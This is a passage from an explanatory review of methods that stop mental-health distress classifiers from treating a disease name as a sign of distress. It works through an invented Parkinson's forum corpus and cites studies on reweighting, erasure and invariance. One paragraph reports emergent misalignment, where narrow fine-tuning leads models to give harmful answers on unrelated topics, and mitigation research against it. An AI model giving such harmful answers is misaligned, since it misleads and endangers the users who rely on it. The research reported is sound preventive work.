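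*MindSET* (Mankarious, Zirikly and colleagues, 2025), a recent successor to SMHD, suggests that the problem persists. The team extended the list of excluded forums but could find only four or five controls per diagnosed user, even after accepting people with fewer posts. They report an F1 score of 86 out of 100 for depression, compared with 70 for the best earlier result on SMHD, and present this as a sign of better data.

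Part of the gain may come from having fewer controls, since a larger share of positive cases raises precision and therefore F1. The 86 is also suspicious because it came from a classifier that used word counts, while BERT, which takes context into account, scored 76. The groups apparently still differ a good deal in vocabulary. On LIWC's measure of emotional language, the depressed users and controls were 0.76 standard deviations apart, whereas no reported LIWC difference in SMHD exceeded 0.31. Mankarious and colleagues may have captured the illness better or sampled two groups that are easier to tell apart for other reasons.

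### Giving counterexamples more weight

The invented corpus does contain 20 calm posts that name Parkinson's. Reweighting makes them count for more during training. Each post gets the weight

weight = P(word) · P(label) / P(word, label)

The top of the fraction is how often the word and label would occur together if they were unrelated, and the bottom is how often they actually do. The name appears in 820 of the 2,000 posts (0.41), half of all posts are controls (0.5), and 20 posts are controls with the name (0.01), so each of those 20 gets a weight of 0.41 × 0.5 / 0.01 = 20.5.

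| Posts | Number | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed, with the name | 800 | 0.51 | 410 |
| Control, with the name | 20 | 20.5 | 410 |
| Distressed, without the name | 200 | 2.95 | 590 |
| Control, without the name | 980 | 0.60 | 590 |

The training algorithm multiplies each post's effect on the model by the post's weight. Posts containing the name now push the classifier equally toward and away from predicting distress, so the name's coefficient is zero. The predicted probability of distress falls from 96.6% to 41.4% for the neurologist and rises from 86.0% to 96.8% for the tenant who can't cope, so the classifier now correctly ranks the tenant higher.

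The weights also correct for "levodopa", which masking missed. The weights of the 480 distressed posts containing the word add up to 246, and so do the weights of the 12 control posts. The method does not correct for posts that discuss the disease without naming it.

Weighting the classes alone would not have removed the shortcut. Yates and colleagues gave rarer classes more weight in one of their self-harm models, but both classes in the invented corpus have 1,000 posts, so this method would weight every post equally.

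The neurologist's new score assumes that exactly 1% of the 20 calm posts about Parkinson's contain "I can't cope", which would be a fifth of a post. In a real sample, the number might be zero or one. Ten control posts contain the phrase. If none of them names the disease, their total weight is 6.0, against 300 for the distressed posts with the phrase, so the phrase indicates distress at odds of 50 to 1. If one of the ten names it, perhaps because a nurse is quoting a patient, the total rises to 25.9 and the odds fall below 12 to 1, compared with true odds of 30 to 1.

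A single wrong label among the 20 would do similar damage. The developer could cap the weights at, say, 5, but the 20 posts would then have a total weight of only 100 against 410, and P(distressed | name) would return to 80%. A large neural network may also memorise the 20 posts, and once it classifies them correctly, even a weight of 20.5 changes little.

### Adding calm texts about the illness

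Collecting new calm posts about Parkinson's helps more than giving the old ones extra weight. If the developer replaces 780 of the 980 control posts that don't name the disease with new calm posts that do, each class will have 800 posts with the name and 200 without it, and every post can have a weight of 1.

Adding posts by calm people about the disease also gives the classifier a more representative sample of how they write about it. If 30% of such posts mention a clinical trial, an estimate of that share from 20 posts has a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 20), or about 10 percentage points. With 800 posts, the standard error is 1.6 points. Reweighting doesn't reduce the error, because it only counts the same 20 posts again.

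The new posts should come from many kinds of writers. If they all came from medical journals, the classifier could learn that a formal style means the writer is calm. It might then flag a nurse's chatty post and miss a distressed researcher who writes formally. A better mixture would include staff bulletins, fundraising appeals, carers' practical questions and matter-of-fact posts by patients. Someone must also check the labels, since a carer asking about medication may well be distressed.

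RSDD, SMHD and MindSET can't supply such controls, because their rules exclude anyone who has mentioned mental health. Even a moderate number might help, since Tu and colleagues found that much of pretrained models' robustness comes from the few training examples that break the pattern.

### Writing matched pairs

If calm posts are hard to find, the developer can make them from distressed ones. An editor takes the patient's sentence, "My doctor told me in March that I have Parkinson's, and I have been terrified ever since," and changes the ending to "and I have been sorting out my paperwork ever since." This keeps the topic but removes the expressed emotion, so the label changes to "not distressed". Adding such minimally edited copies with the opposite label is called counterfactual data augmentation.

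This editing works best in both directions. If the developer makes a calm version of each of the 1,000 distressed posts and a distressed version of each of the 1,000 controls, the name appears in 820 of the 2,000 distressed posts and 820 of the 2,000 calm ones. The name is then no longer linked with the label, and neither is any other word the editors left unchanged, including "levodopa".

Writing 2,000 edits by hand is slow, so developers increasingly give the work to language models. *CoBA* (2025) describes a method that aims to counter several biases at once. It turns a text into simple statements of subject, relation and object, such as "patient – fears – diagnosis", then changes some of them and has a language model write a new text from the result. The paper also reports that data generated for one classifier may not help another, so a published set of pairs may be of little use for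 a new model.

Generated pairs can introduce new shortcuts. If people wrote all the distressed posts and a language model wrote all the calm ones, a classifier can learn to recognise the language model's style instead of calm. Having the language model rewrite both posts in each pair reduces this risk, and so does editing some distressed posts to be calm and some calm posts to be distressed. The developer can check by training a separate classifier to tell edited posts from originals. If it succeeds easily and one label has more edited posts than the other, the data contain a new shortcut.

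Human editors also introduce patterns of their own. If an editor always replaces "terrified" with "relieved", the classifier learns those two words and little about other ways to express fear. Even Keeman's carefully written pairs differed enough in vocabulary that VADER scored the two halves differently.

Editing a post can change what it expresses, but not whether its writer has depression. Matched pairs therefore suit labels for expressed distress but not labels based on a questionnaire or a diagnosis, because nobody knows which words would have been different if the writer had been well.

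### Labelling whose condition it is

Sometimes the texts are fine and the labels are too crude. A search for diagnosis statements can't separate a writer's own diagnosis from one that is quoted, hypothetical or someone else's. *How Mental Health Self-Disclosure Becomes Visible* (2026) began with 83,140 Reddit authors whose posts contained both a phrase such as "I was diagnosed with" and a mental health term. Only 739 remained after the researchers required an explicit statement about the author, a single named condition and no expression of doubt. Strict labeling greatly reduced the data, though not all of the excluded authors were false matches, since the rules also removed people with several diagnoses.

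Jin and colleagues gave similar rules to the language model that labelled their Weibo posts. A post counts as evidence of a disorder if it reports a diagnosis, prescribed medication, treatment or a plain statement of having the disorder. The model must also determine whether the post describes a real event that happened to the right person. A hospital's advice to patients, a list of symptoms and "I really suspect that I have" the disorder don't count. A psychiatrist's lecture notes would therefore be a negative example on the right topic, which is what the neurologist needs.

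Besides the 12 errors among 100 marked posts, the researchers found 18 missed cases among 100 unmarked ones, and they report a recall of 83%. That figure depends on the equal numbers of marked and unmarked posts they checked. If the model marked only one post in ten across the whole collection, the same error rates would mean a recall of about 35%.

For autism and ADHD, which begin in childhood, a parent's report about a child counts as evidence, whereas the other five disorders require a statement about the writer. An account labelled "autism" may therefore belong to a mother who isn't autistic. This shows in the community posts, where family words were 1.5 percentage points more common in the autism group than among controls and 2.4 points more common in the ADHD group, but at most 0.3 points more common for any other disorder. A classifier trained on these labels could learn that talking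 about one's children is a sign of autism.

Human annotators drew the distinction more finely for 38 symptoms and 12 kinds of life event. They coded each as 1 if the post mentioned it and the writer was experiencing it or still affected by it, 0 if the post mentioned it without clearly attributing it to the writer, and −1 if the post didn't mention it. About 15% of the mentions of depressed mood and 84% of the mentions of legal trouble were not clearly attributed to the writer. Where both annotators saw a mention, they agreed fairly well on whose experience it was (average kappa 0.72).

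But before training their symptom classifiers, Jin and colleagues merged the codes 1 and 0, because they wanted to detect whether a post mentions a symptom. The classifiers were therefore not trained to distinguish "my brother can't get out of bed" from "I can't get out of bed". If Jin and colleagues had kept the codes separate, they could have used the same 13,723 posts to train classifiers to make this distinction.

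## Can the model be changed to ignore the topic?

A developer who cannot find or write enough calm posts about an illness can keep the training texts and change the model instead. Most methods treat the classifier as two parts, either of which can contain the shortcut. An encoder, such as BERT, converts a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. A final layer, usually a form of logistic regression, then converts the embedding into a probability of distress.

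### Gradient reversal

*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, a 2014 paper, introduced gradient reversal for models that have to work on data from a new source. The developer attaches a second predictor, which learns to tell from the embedding what a text is about. Training adjusts this topic predictor to lower its own loss, but adjusts the encoder to minimise

L(distress) − λ · L(topic)

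Here L(distress) is the loss of the distress classifier, L(topic) is the loss of the topic predictor, and λ (lambda) sets the weight of the topic loss. Suppose λ is 0.5. An encoder with a distress loss of 0.20 and a topic loss of 0.10 scores 0.15. Another has a slightly worse distress loss of 0.25 and a topic loss of 0.69, the loss from guessing, and scores −0.095. The lower score is better, so training moves toward the second encoder.

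The method takes its name from a layer between the encoder and the topic predictor. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) explains that this layer passes the embedding on unchanged but reverses the sign of the adjustments sent back to the encoder during training. Training therefore pushes the encoder to make the topic harder to predict.

Gradient reversal needs a topic label for every training text, which a word search can often supply. However, the distress label may itself reveal the topic. In the invented corpus, guessing that every distressed post names Parkinson's and that no control post does would be right for 1,780 of the 2,000 posts, or 89%. To remove everything the topic predictor could use, the encoder would also have to remove information about distress. The method is therefore safest when topic and label are nearly unrelated, either in the original data or after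 reweighting.

In Wegge and Klinger's tests on unseen topics, gradient reversal had mixed results for emotion labels and lowered the scores for all three sets of appraisal labels by 10 to 19 points.

### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a small group of texts has little influence on the model. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) sorts the training texts into groups and minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

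minimise over models: max over groups g of L(g)

For a distress classifier, the groups would be the four combinations of distress and disease name. In the invented corpus, the neurologist belongs to a group of 20 posts. The loss on a post is −ln p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. With the disease name and "I can't cope" as the only cues, logistic regression produces these losses:

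| Group | Posts | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed, disease named | 800 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Not distressed, disease named | 20 | 3.41 | 0.60 |
| Distressed, disease not named | 200 | 1.49 | 0.60 |
| Not distressed, disease not named | 980 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| All posts | 2,000 | 0.27 | 0.60 |

Group DRO sets the disease name's weight to zero, with almost the same effect as reweighting. The predicted probability of distress falls to 43% for the neurologist and rises to 97% for the tenant. The average loss more than doubles because the classifier no longer uses a cue that worked well on this corpus, and the remaining cue appears in only 30% of distressed posts.

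Like reweighting, group DRO can fail if a neural network memorises its training texts. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) tested group DRO on the MNLI (MultiNLI) sentence pairs. Contradictory pairs in this dataset often contain words such as "never" and "nothing", so a model can learn to treat negation as a sign of contradiction. Only 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs contained such a word and had a second sentence that followed from the first.

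When Sagawa and colleagues trained BERT until it fitted nearly every training pair, group DRO raised accuracy on the worst test group only from 65.7% to 66.4%. The training loss was already close to zero in every group, so group DRO had little left to improve. When they stopped training early, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 66.0% with ordinary training to 77.7%, while average accuracy fell from 82.8% to 81.4%.

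The researchers also suggest adding C/√n to each group's loss during training, where n is the group's size and C is a constant the developer chooses. This compensates for small groups, on which a model tends to do worse with new texts than with training texts. The added term would be seven times as large for the 20 calm posts about Parkinson's as for the 980 other controls.

Group DRO requires a group label for every training text, so the developer has to know about the shortcut in advance. Assigning those labels by searching for "Parkinson's" would put a post that mentions only levodopa in the wrong group.

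### Retraining only the last layer

A method that needs less computation starts from the idea that the encoder may already have learned the right features. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, demonstrated this with pictures of birds pasted onto backgrounds. They trained a network on images in which every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land. When birds appeared on the wrong background, its accuracy on the worst group was 38.4%. Its accuracy was 94% on plain grey backgrounds, so the network had learned to recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight.

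Kirichenko and colleagues qualify the earlier finding that networks may rely entirely on the simplest feature. In the same kind of experiment, they also got networks that were always wrong when the simple feature was misleading. But they could often still recover the complex feature from the embedding, except when it was much harder to learn and the simple feature predicted the label perfectly.

Their method, Deep Feature Reweighting, first trains the whole network as usual. It then keeps the encoder unchanged and replaces the final layer with a new one, fitted on a small set of texts in which all the groups are equally large. The table compares the method's accuracy, in per cent, with that of others on two text datasets. One of these, Just Train Twice, looks for the difficult minority examples without group labels, which it uses only to choose its settings.

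| Method | Group labels needed | MultiNLI, worst group | MultiNLI, average | CivilComments, worst group | CivilComments, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 65.9 | 82.8 | 55.6 | 92.1 |
| Just Train Twice | Held-out texts | 72.6 | 78.6 | 69.3 | 91.1 |
| Group DRO | All texts | 77.7 | 81.4 | 69.9 | 88.9 |
| Last-layer retraining | Held-out texts | 74.7 | 82.1 | 70.1 | 87.2 |

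CivilComments is the closer parallel to a distress classifier. The model classifies online comments as toxic or not, and a mention of a group such as Muslims or women can act as the topic word. All three methods raised accuracy on the worst-performing group of comments by about 14 points, but the best method still misclassified 30% of that group.

The balanced texts should be new to the encoder, because reusing training texts worked less well. In the invented corpus, the 20 calm posts about Parkinson's would allow a balanced set of only 80 posts, and withholding them would leave the encoder with no calm posts about Parkinson's to train on. The standard version of BERT passes 768 numbers to the final layer, which has to weight each one. Kirichenko and colleagues used a penalty that sets many of these weights to zero, but 80 posts would still be very few for choosing the rest. The developer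 would have to collect more calm posts about Parkinson's, though only enough to fit one layer.

Later work has mostly confirmed the method and its main condition. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) states that success depends on the model having already learned the real features during ordinary training. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied the method to medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that it can improve results for the group on which the model performs worst, but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

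The tests have changed little. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) proposes a newer method but again evaluates it on BERT, using MultiNLI and CivilComments as the text datasets and comparing it with group DRO and other methods. These benchmarks provide little evidence of how much such training would help a current large language model.

### Erasing the topic from the embedding

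Concept erasure removes topic information from the embedding before the embedding reaches the final layer. An early method, Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to detect the topic, removes the direction in the embedding that the classifier uses, and repeats both steps many times.

A small example shows what one such step does. Suppose that an embedding has only two numbers. Mentioning Parkinson's moves it in the direction (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1, and expressing distress moves it by (0, 2). To erase the topic direction, the program calculates how far the distress vector extends along it and subtracts that part:

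(0, 2) · (0.8, 0.6) = 0 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.6 = 1.2

(0, 2) − 1.2 × (0.8, 0.6) = (−0.96, 1.28)

The result has length √(0.96² + 1.28²) = 1.6. Distress has lost a fifth of its original length of 2 because the two directions are not at right angles. If they were parallel, distress would disappear.

Instead of subtracting at a right angle, the program could turn every embedding (x, y) into (0, y − 0.75x), which also reduces the topic direction to zero but leaves the distress vector at (0, 2). If texts vary randomly by the same amount in both numbers, however, this formula makes that variation 1.25 times as large. Since 2 / 1.25 is again 1.6, distress is exactly as hard to distinguish from random variation as it was with right-angle subtraction.

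*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph et al., 2023) presents a way to erase a topic that changes the embeddings as little as possible on average. The paper proves that no linear classifier can detect a topic better than a constant guess if, and only if, texts with and without the topic have the same average embedding. The method therefore removes the difference between the two averages in a single calculation. To erase part-of-speech information from BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, whereas 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left some of the information detectable.

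### What erasure does when topic and distress go together

The two-dimensional example assumed that the developer already knew the pure topic direction. Comparing averages will not find it in the invented corpus, because 97.6% of posts that name Parkinson's are distressed, compared with 16.9% of the others. The difference between the two groups' averages is T + 0.81D, where T is the effect of the disease name and D is the effect of distress.

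Erasing this difference makes T + 0.81D equal to zero, so the remainder of T must equal −0.81 times the remainder of D. Taking a calm post that doesn't name the disease as the starting point, the four kinds of post end up in these positions:

| Post | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Library opening hours | 0 | 0 |
| Tenant in distress | D | D′ |
| Neurologist's summary | T | −0.81D′ |
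| Frightened patient | T + D | 0.19D′ |

D′ is what remains of the distress signal after the change. The disease name now counts as a sign of calm. The neurologist's post no longer triggers a false alarm, but the frightened patient's post is almost indistinguishable from the library notice. The method guarantees that posts with and without the name have equal averages, and here both average 0.17D′.

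He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this conflict is general. When the topic and the label are associated, no eraser can remove the topic's linear traces both from the whole collection and from each label separately, unless it also removes every linear trace of the label. Their alternative, Task-Conditional LEACE, compares averages within each label. In the invented corpus, it would compare distressed posts with other distressed posts and calm posts with other calm ones, and so find T alone. Erasing T would then cause the milder loss seen in the first example. The developer needs distress and topic labels for the texts used to fit the eraser, but not for new ones.

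He and colleagues tested this on images. In chest X-rays, a chest tube is strongly associated with a collapsed lung. After ordinary LEACE, a classifier could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. The new version recovered most of the diagnostic performance lost with ordinary LEACE, without making the tube much easier to detect. Whether it works as well on distress and disease names is an open question.

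Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's embeddings of short biographies and then predicted each person's profession. Accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the researchers refitted the classifier on the erased embeddings, accuracy rose only to 78.1% and the gap grew back to 0.158. Retraining after erasure can therefore restore much of a shortcut's effect.

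LEACE does not protect against nonlinear classifiers. If the edited embedding passes through more layers of a neural network, those layers may recover the topic. Belrose and colleagues suspect that it is not feasible to prevent this in general without damaging the embedding.

### Removing features that people can interpret

The methods so far need labels for the topic. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, instead had a person inspect the features that a classifier used and decide which were irrelevant. The individual numbers inside a language model rarely have a clear meaning, so the researchers used sparse autoencoders. These are additional networks that rewrite a model's internal numbers as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at once:

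x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₙvₙ + b + error

Here x is the list of internal numbers, each v is the direction of one feature, each f is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. Many of these features respond to something a person can name, such as words associated with women.

Marks and colleagues tested their method, SHIFT, on a classifier built on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. They trained it only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so nothing in the training data showed whether the label meant gender or profession. They found 67 features that influenced the classifier's answers, looked at texts that activated each one, and switched off the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession. They then tested it on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched each person's profession and the percentage that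 matched their gender.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features switched off | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| Switched off, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The retrained classifier did about as well as one trained on balanced data, although it had seen no male nurses or female professors. A developer could similarly switch off a distress classifier's features for drug names, clinics and diseases while keeping those for fear and despair. This might catch related words that masking misses. It would work less well if one feature responded to both illness and fear. The developer would also need sparse autoencoders for the model, and these are expensive to train.

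Later evaluations automated the human judgement. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) had a language model decide which features to remove, and applied the method to Gemma-2-2B, a model about 30 times larger than Pythia-70M. Scores with and without this filter were closely correlated (r = 0.81), so a cheaper automatic choice gave similar rankings. *SAEBench* (2025) turned the test into a standard score:

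score = (accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (accuracy with correct training − original accuracy)

By this formula, the original experiment scores (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86, before retraining. But the benchmark chooses features with a classifier trained on the unwanted attribute. It therefore needs the labels SHIFT was designed to avoid, and it measures how well an autoencoder separates the features more than how well a person could pick them out. Researchers still use the score, for example in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026).

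*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that logistic regression applied directly to a model's internal numbers often performed better on altered test texts, such as translations, than a classifier based on a single sparse autoencoder feature. The study tested detecting concepts, not removing them, so it doesn't contradict the result on biographies. But it suggests that a feature may track its concept less reliably than its description implies.

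### Blocking a concept during fine-tuning

Switching off a feature in a finished classifier doesn't change what the model learned in training. In 2025, Casademunt and colleagues instead removed an unwanted concept from the model's internal numbers throughout fine-tuning, so that the model could not learn to rely on it. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) note that the developer has to know and label the concept, and that removing it also deletes knowledge the model may need. A distress classifier with no representation of Parkinson's might fail to understand a patient who writes, "The shaking has started in my other hand."

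Their own method, GRASP, tries to remove the correlation and leave the concept. It has three steps:

1. Fine-tune the model normally and record how its weights changed.
2. Find the strongest single pattern in that change at each place where weights were adjusted.
3. Start again from the original model and, at every training step, subtract the part of the adjustment that follows this pattern.

The method does not require labels for the unwanted concept. It assumes that all the training texts share the concept and that the original model would not have predicted its link to the task, so the concept stands out in the weight changes.

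Two of the three tests concerned emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. GRASP prevented this entirely in a coding model with 32 billion parameters, which kept 98% of its performance on the task, and reduced it about fivefold in a smaller model trained on bad medical advice. The third test used data closer to a support-forum corpus. Fine-tuning on financial advice from right-leaning Reddit posts had shifted a model's answers on unrelated political questions to the right, and GRASP cut this shift by more than half.

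GRASP's assumption may not hold for disease names. If a model has already learned in pretraining that people write fearfully about Parkinson's, posts from a support forum will add little to that pattern, and the link between the disease name and fear may not stand out. GRASP is also designed to preserve what the model learned earlier, which would include that link.

Studies also conflict on where to intervene. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), removing a small set of directions from the model's internal numbers during fine-tuning lowered the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Removing the same set from the weight adjustments, as GRASP does with its own directions, had no effect. The two studies found their directions in different ways, which may explain the conflicting results. Neither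 study used a topic word or measured emotion.

### Asking a language model for evidence

Many developers now give texts to a large language model with instructions and train nothing. They can't reweight its training data, and if they reach it through a company's service, they can't edit its internal numbers either. What they control is the prompt. A prompt that asks only "Is this writer distressed?" lets the model answer from the topic alone. Three further requirements make that harder:

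- Quote the words that express an emotion or describe a symptom.
- Name the experiencer, meaning the person those words are about.
- Answer "not stated" if the text doesn't reveal the writer's own state.

Correct answers to such a prompt would look like this:

| Text | Quotation | Experiencer | Writer's state |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My doctor told me in March that I have Parkinson's, and I have been terrified ever since." | "I have been terrified ever since" | The writer | Fear |
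| "Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine-producing cells, and a tremor is often the first sign." | None | None | Not stated |
| "My father has hardly spoken since he heard it was Parkinson's." | "has hardly spoken" | The writer's father | Not stated |
| "The drug company was terrified of a lawsuit." | "was terrified" | The drug company | Not stated |

The order of the quotation, the experiencer and the label matters because a language model produces its answer word by word, and each word depends on those before it. The quotation and the experiencer can influence the label if they come first, but if the label comes first, the model may just select a quotation that fits it.

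An ordinary program can enforce part of this. It can check that the quotation appears word for word in the text, reject a quotation that is only a disease name, and change the label to "not stated" if the experiencer is someone else. It cannot check whether the quotation supports the label, and lack of support was the main problem with GPT-5's diagnoses in the study by Ronaghi and colleagues.

A prompt that offers only "distressed" and "not distressed" forces the model to make a claim about the neurologist that her text can't support. Adding "not stated" as a third option lets the model avoid this, but it may not use the option, since Inoshita and colleagues found that some models underuse "neutral".

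Evidence on how well such prompts work is mostly indirect. Like the warning in Sakib and colleagues' tests on drug use, a cautious prompt may make a model report less distress for all texts without making it less sensitive to the topic. The two-by-two test can distinguish these effects. If the new prompt lowers the scores of calm texts about Parkinson's and recycling equally, the model has become more cautious, but the disease name still influences its scores as much as before.

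The same test should include distressed texts without emotion words, because a model that is strictly required to quote evidence may miss the distress in them. For example, a patient may write only that she sat in the car for an hour after her appointment. If the prompt accepts described behaviour as evidence, the model can quote that sentence, but it then has to judge what the behaviour means.

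## When is the topic real evidence about the writer?

Masking, reweighting and erasing a disease name are all meant to make a classifier ignore it. That is right if the name has no connection with the writer's state, but people who are ill often write about their illness.

### The case for keeping the topic

Studies such as *How Mental Health Self-Disclosure Becomes Visible* begin with people who name their own condition, but topic can be linked to illness before that point. *Understanding Depressive Symptoms and Psychosocial Stressors on Twitter* cites research in which Twitter users typically showed heightened medical concerns before the onset of depression. In the study by Kelley and colleagues, even words beginning with "depress" were slightly informative about symptoms.

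A word can therefore raise the probability of a condition even if it expresses no emotion. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

odds after seeing the word = odds before × P(word | condition) / P(word | no condition)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. For "Parkinson's" on the invented charity website, it is 80% / 30%, or 2.7, which raises the probability of distress from 5% to 12.3%. A service that discards this evidence loses the most with people who hide their feelings. Someone who never writes "I can't cope" may still ask about antidepressant doses, and a doctor would take that question into account.

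### Why the writer matters

The weak point of this argument is the bottom half of the fraction. How often people without the condition use the word depends on who they are and why they are writing. A neurologist names Parkinson's on good days and bad days because it is her job. Suppose the charity can separate posts by its staff and researchers from posts by visitors:

| Writers | Posts | From distressed writers | Naming the disease | Naming it, from distressed writers |
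|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and researchers | 3,000 | 60 (2.0%) | 2,700 | 54 (2.0%) |
| Visitors | 7,000 | 440 (6.3%) | 550 | 346 (62.9%) |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 500 (5.0%) | 3,250 | 400 (12.3%) |

Naming the disease is strong evidence that a visitor is distressed but no evidence that a staff member is, so the overall figure of 12.3% is wrong for both groups. The figure for visitors who name the disease is also unstable. If 1,000 calm visitors repost a news story about a celebrity's diagnosis, that figure drops from 62.9% to 22.3%, even though the distressed visitors write exactly as before.

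Most classifiers receive a text but no information about whether its writer is a patient, a carer or a reporter. On Bluesky, where all three post, Llama marked nearly every disclosure, but only 28% of the posts it marked were disclosures.

### What should happen when the topic changes

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, used causal analysis to state exactly what it means for a model to ignore something. Let Z be the aspect that should not matter, here the topic, and let X(z) be the text a person would have written if Z had been z. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

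f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′

An invariant distress classifier would give the neurologist the same score if, in the same mood, she had written about recycling. Nobody can observe that other text, so Veitch and colleagues worked out what invariance implies for data that people can collect. The answer depends on what causes what:

- If the writer's state causes the text, as when the label comes from a questionnaire, the scores must be unrelated to the topic among distressed writers and, separately, among calm ones.
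- If the text causes the label, as when a reader judges what a post expresses, and some common cause links topic and label, the scores must be unrelated to the topic across all texts.

In the invented corpus, the disease name and distress are strongly linked, so forcing posts with and without the name to have the same scores overall would remove much of the distress signal, as ordinary concept erasure did. The developer's selection of posts created this link, and for such links Veitch and colleagues recommend comparing scores within each label instead.

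They tested both conditions by fine-tuning BERT on Amazon reviews with a penalty for violating one or the other. In one test, they altered the words "the" and "a" to carry a hidden signal correlated with the review's score. With the penalty that matched the causal structure, reversing the signal changed 1.4% of the predictions. With the mismatched penalty, it changed at least 2.8%, and accuracy fell. In a test with real reviews, the mismatched penalty made models more sensitive to the words they were supposed to ignore.

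An invariant model also loses useful information when topic and mood shape the same words. A Parkinson's patient may be frightened to write "I couldn't do up my buttons this morning," a sentence that would not appear in a post about recycling. Veitch and colleagues show that an invariant model discards such information even if it would help wherever people use the model. They leave the analyst to decide whether a given link is spurious for the purpose at hand.

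Statistics alone cannot make that decision. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, considers the sentence "the pizza was amazing" in a collection where reviewers tend to like pizza. In his simplified model, the strength of this preference is α, and

P(favourable | "pizza") = (1 + α) / 2

If α is 0.6, 80% of the reviews that mention pizza are favourable. The word helps predict a review's verdict but, as with "Spielberg", replacing it does not change that verdict.

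A word can also affect the meaning without being correlated with the label. In a collection with equal numbers of the reviews "it was great", "it wasn't disappointing", "it was disappointing" and "it wasn't great", each of the words "was", "wasn't", "great" and "disappointing" occurs equally often in favourable and unfavourable reviews, so none is informative alone. But changing "was" to "wasn't" always reverses the meaning. A test such as the one by Gardner and colleagues would flag "pizza" in the first collection and nothing in this one. Eisenstein concludes that spurious correlations can't be meaningfully defined without knowledge of the subject. Deciding whether a disease name is a spurious signal therefore requires knowing why people write it.

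### Irrelevant words and insufficient words

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, by Joshi, Pan and He, turns this knowledge into two probabilities:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that a text would lose its label if another word replaced this one.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that a text without the label would gain it if someone added the word.

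The probability of necessity and the probability of sufficiency are both low for "Spielberg" in a film review, so the name is irrelevant. "Not" is relevant but insufficient. Its probability of necessity is high because removing it often reverses a sentence's meaning, but its probability of sufficiency is low because its effect depends on the words around it.

Whether a disease name is real evidence about the writer depends on the label. If the label is "expresses distress", "Parkinson's" is irrelevant, since the patient would sound just as terrified of another disease. If the label is "discloses having Parkinson's", the patient must name the disease, but the name alone is not enough, because "my father has Parkinson's" also contains it. Masking the name would therefore help a classifier that detects distress but ruin one that detects disclosure.

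A developer can balance the data or remove the word if it is irrelevant. If the word is relevant but insufficient on its own, the developer has to keep it and add more examples of the combinations that change its effect, such as "I don't have", "my father has" and "I treat people with".

Joshi and colleagues tested this difference on the MNLI sentence pairs with RoBERTa. Their irrelevant feature was a pair of exclamation marks added to some sentences, and their insufficient feature was the overlap in words between the two sentences. They balanced the data so that neither feature predicted the label, then trained on examples with a feature and tested on examples without it, and vice versa. The exclamation marks made little difference, but models trained on pairs with high overlap did poorly on pairs with low overlap, which call for different knowledge. Erasing the overlap information from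 the embeddings sharply reduced accuracy on the most affected group, while erasing the exclamation mark information hardly changed it.

Words that are relevant to a label but insufficient to determine it are also harder to test. Swapping one irrelevant name for another should leave the prediction unchanged, but to test "not" or "Parkinson's" in a disclosure, a researcher must keep the word and change its context, which can make the text harder to classify for other reasons. RoBERTa was tested on sentence pairs that had high word overlap but in which the second sentence did not follow from the first. It was right 93.6% of the time on pairs from MNLI and 56.2% on pairs from a purpose-built test with less familiar grammar. Similarly, a classifier that fails on "it isn't as though I don't have Parkinson's" may be failing more because of the double negative than because it relies on the disease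 name.

### Missing people who are ill

A model can also make the opposite error and miss a disorder that a person has. In *When Symptoms Are Not Enough*, Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues (2026) tested five language models on interviews with 555 adults about stressful experiences, their reactions and the support they had received. The interviewers did not ask directly about psychiatric symptoms. The correct labels came from separate structured diagnostic interviews, in which clinicians diagnosed an anxiety disorder in 27.0% of participants, major depression in 14.6% and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) in 22.5%.

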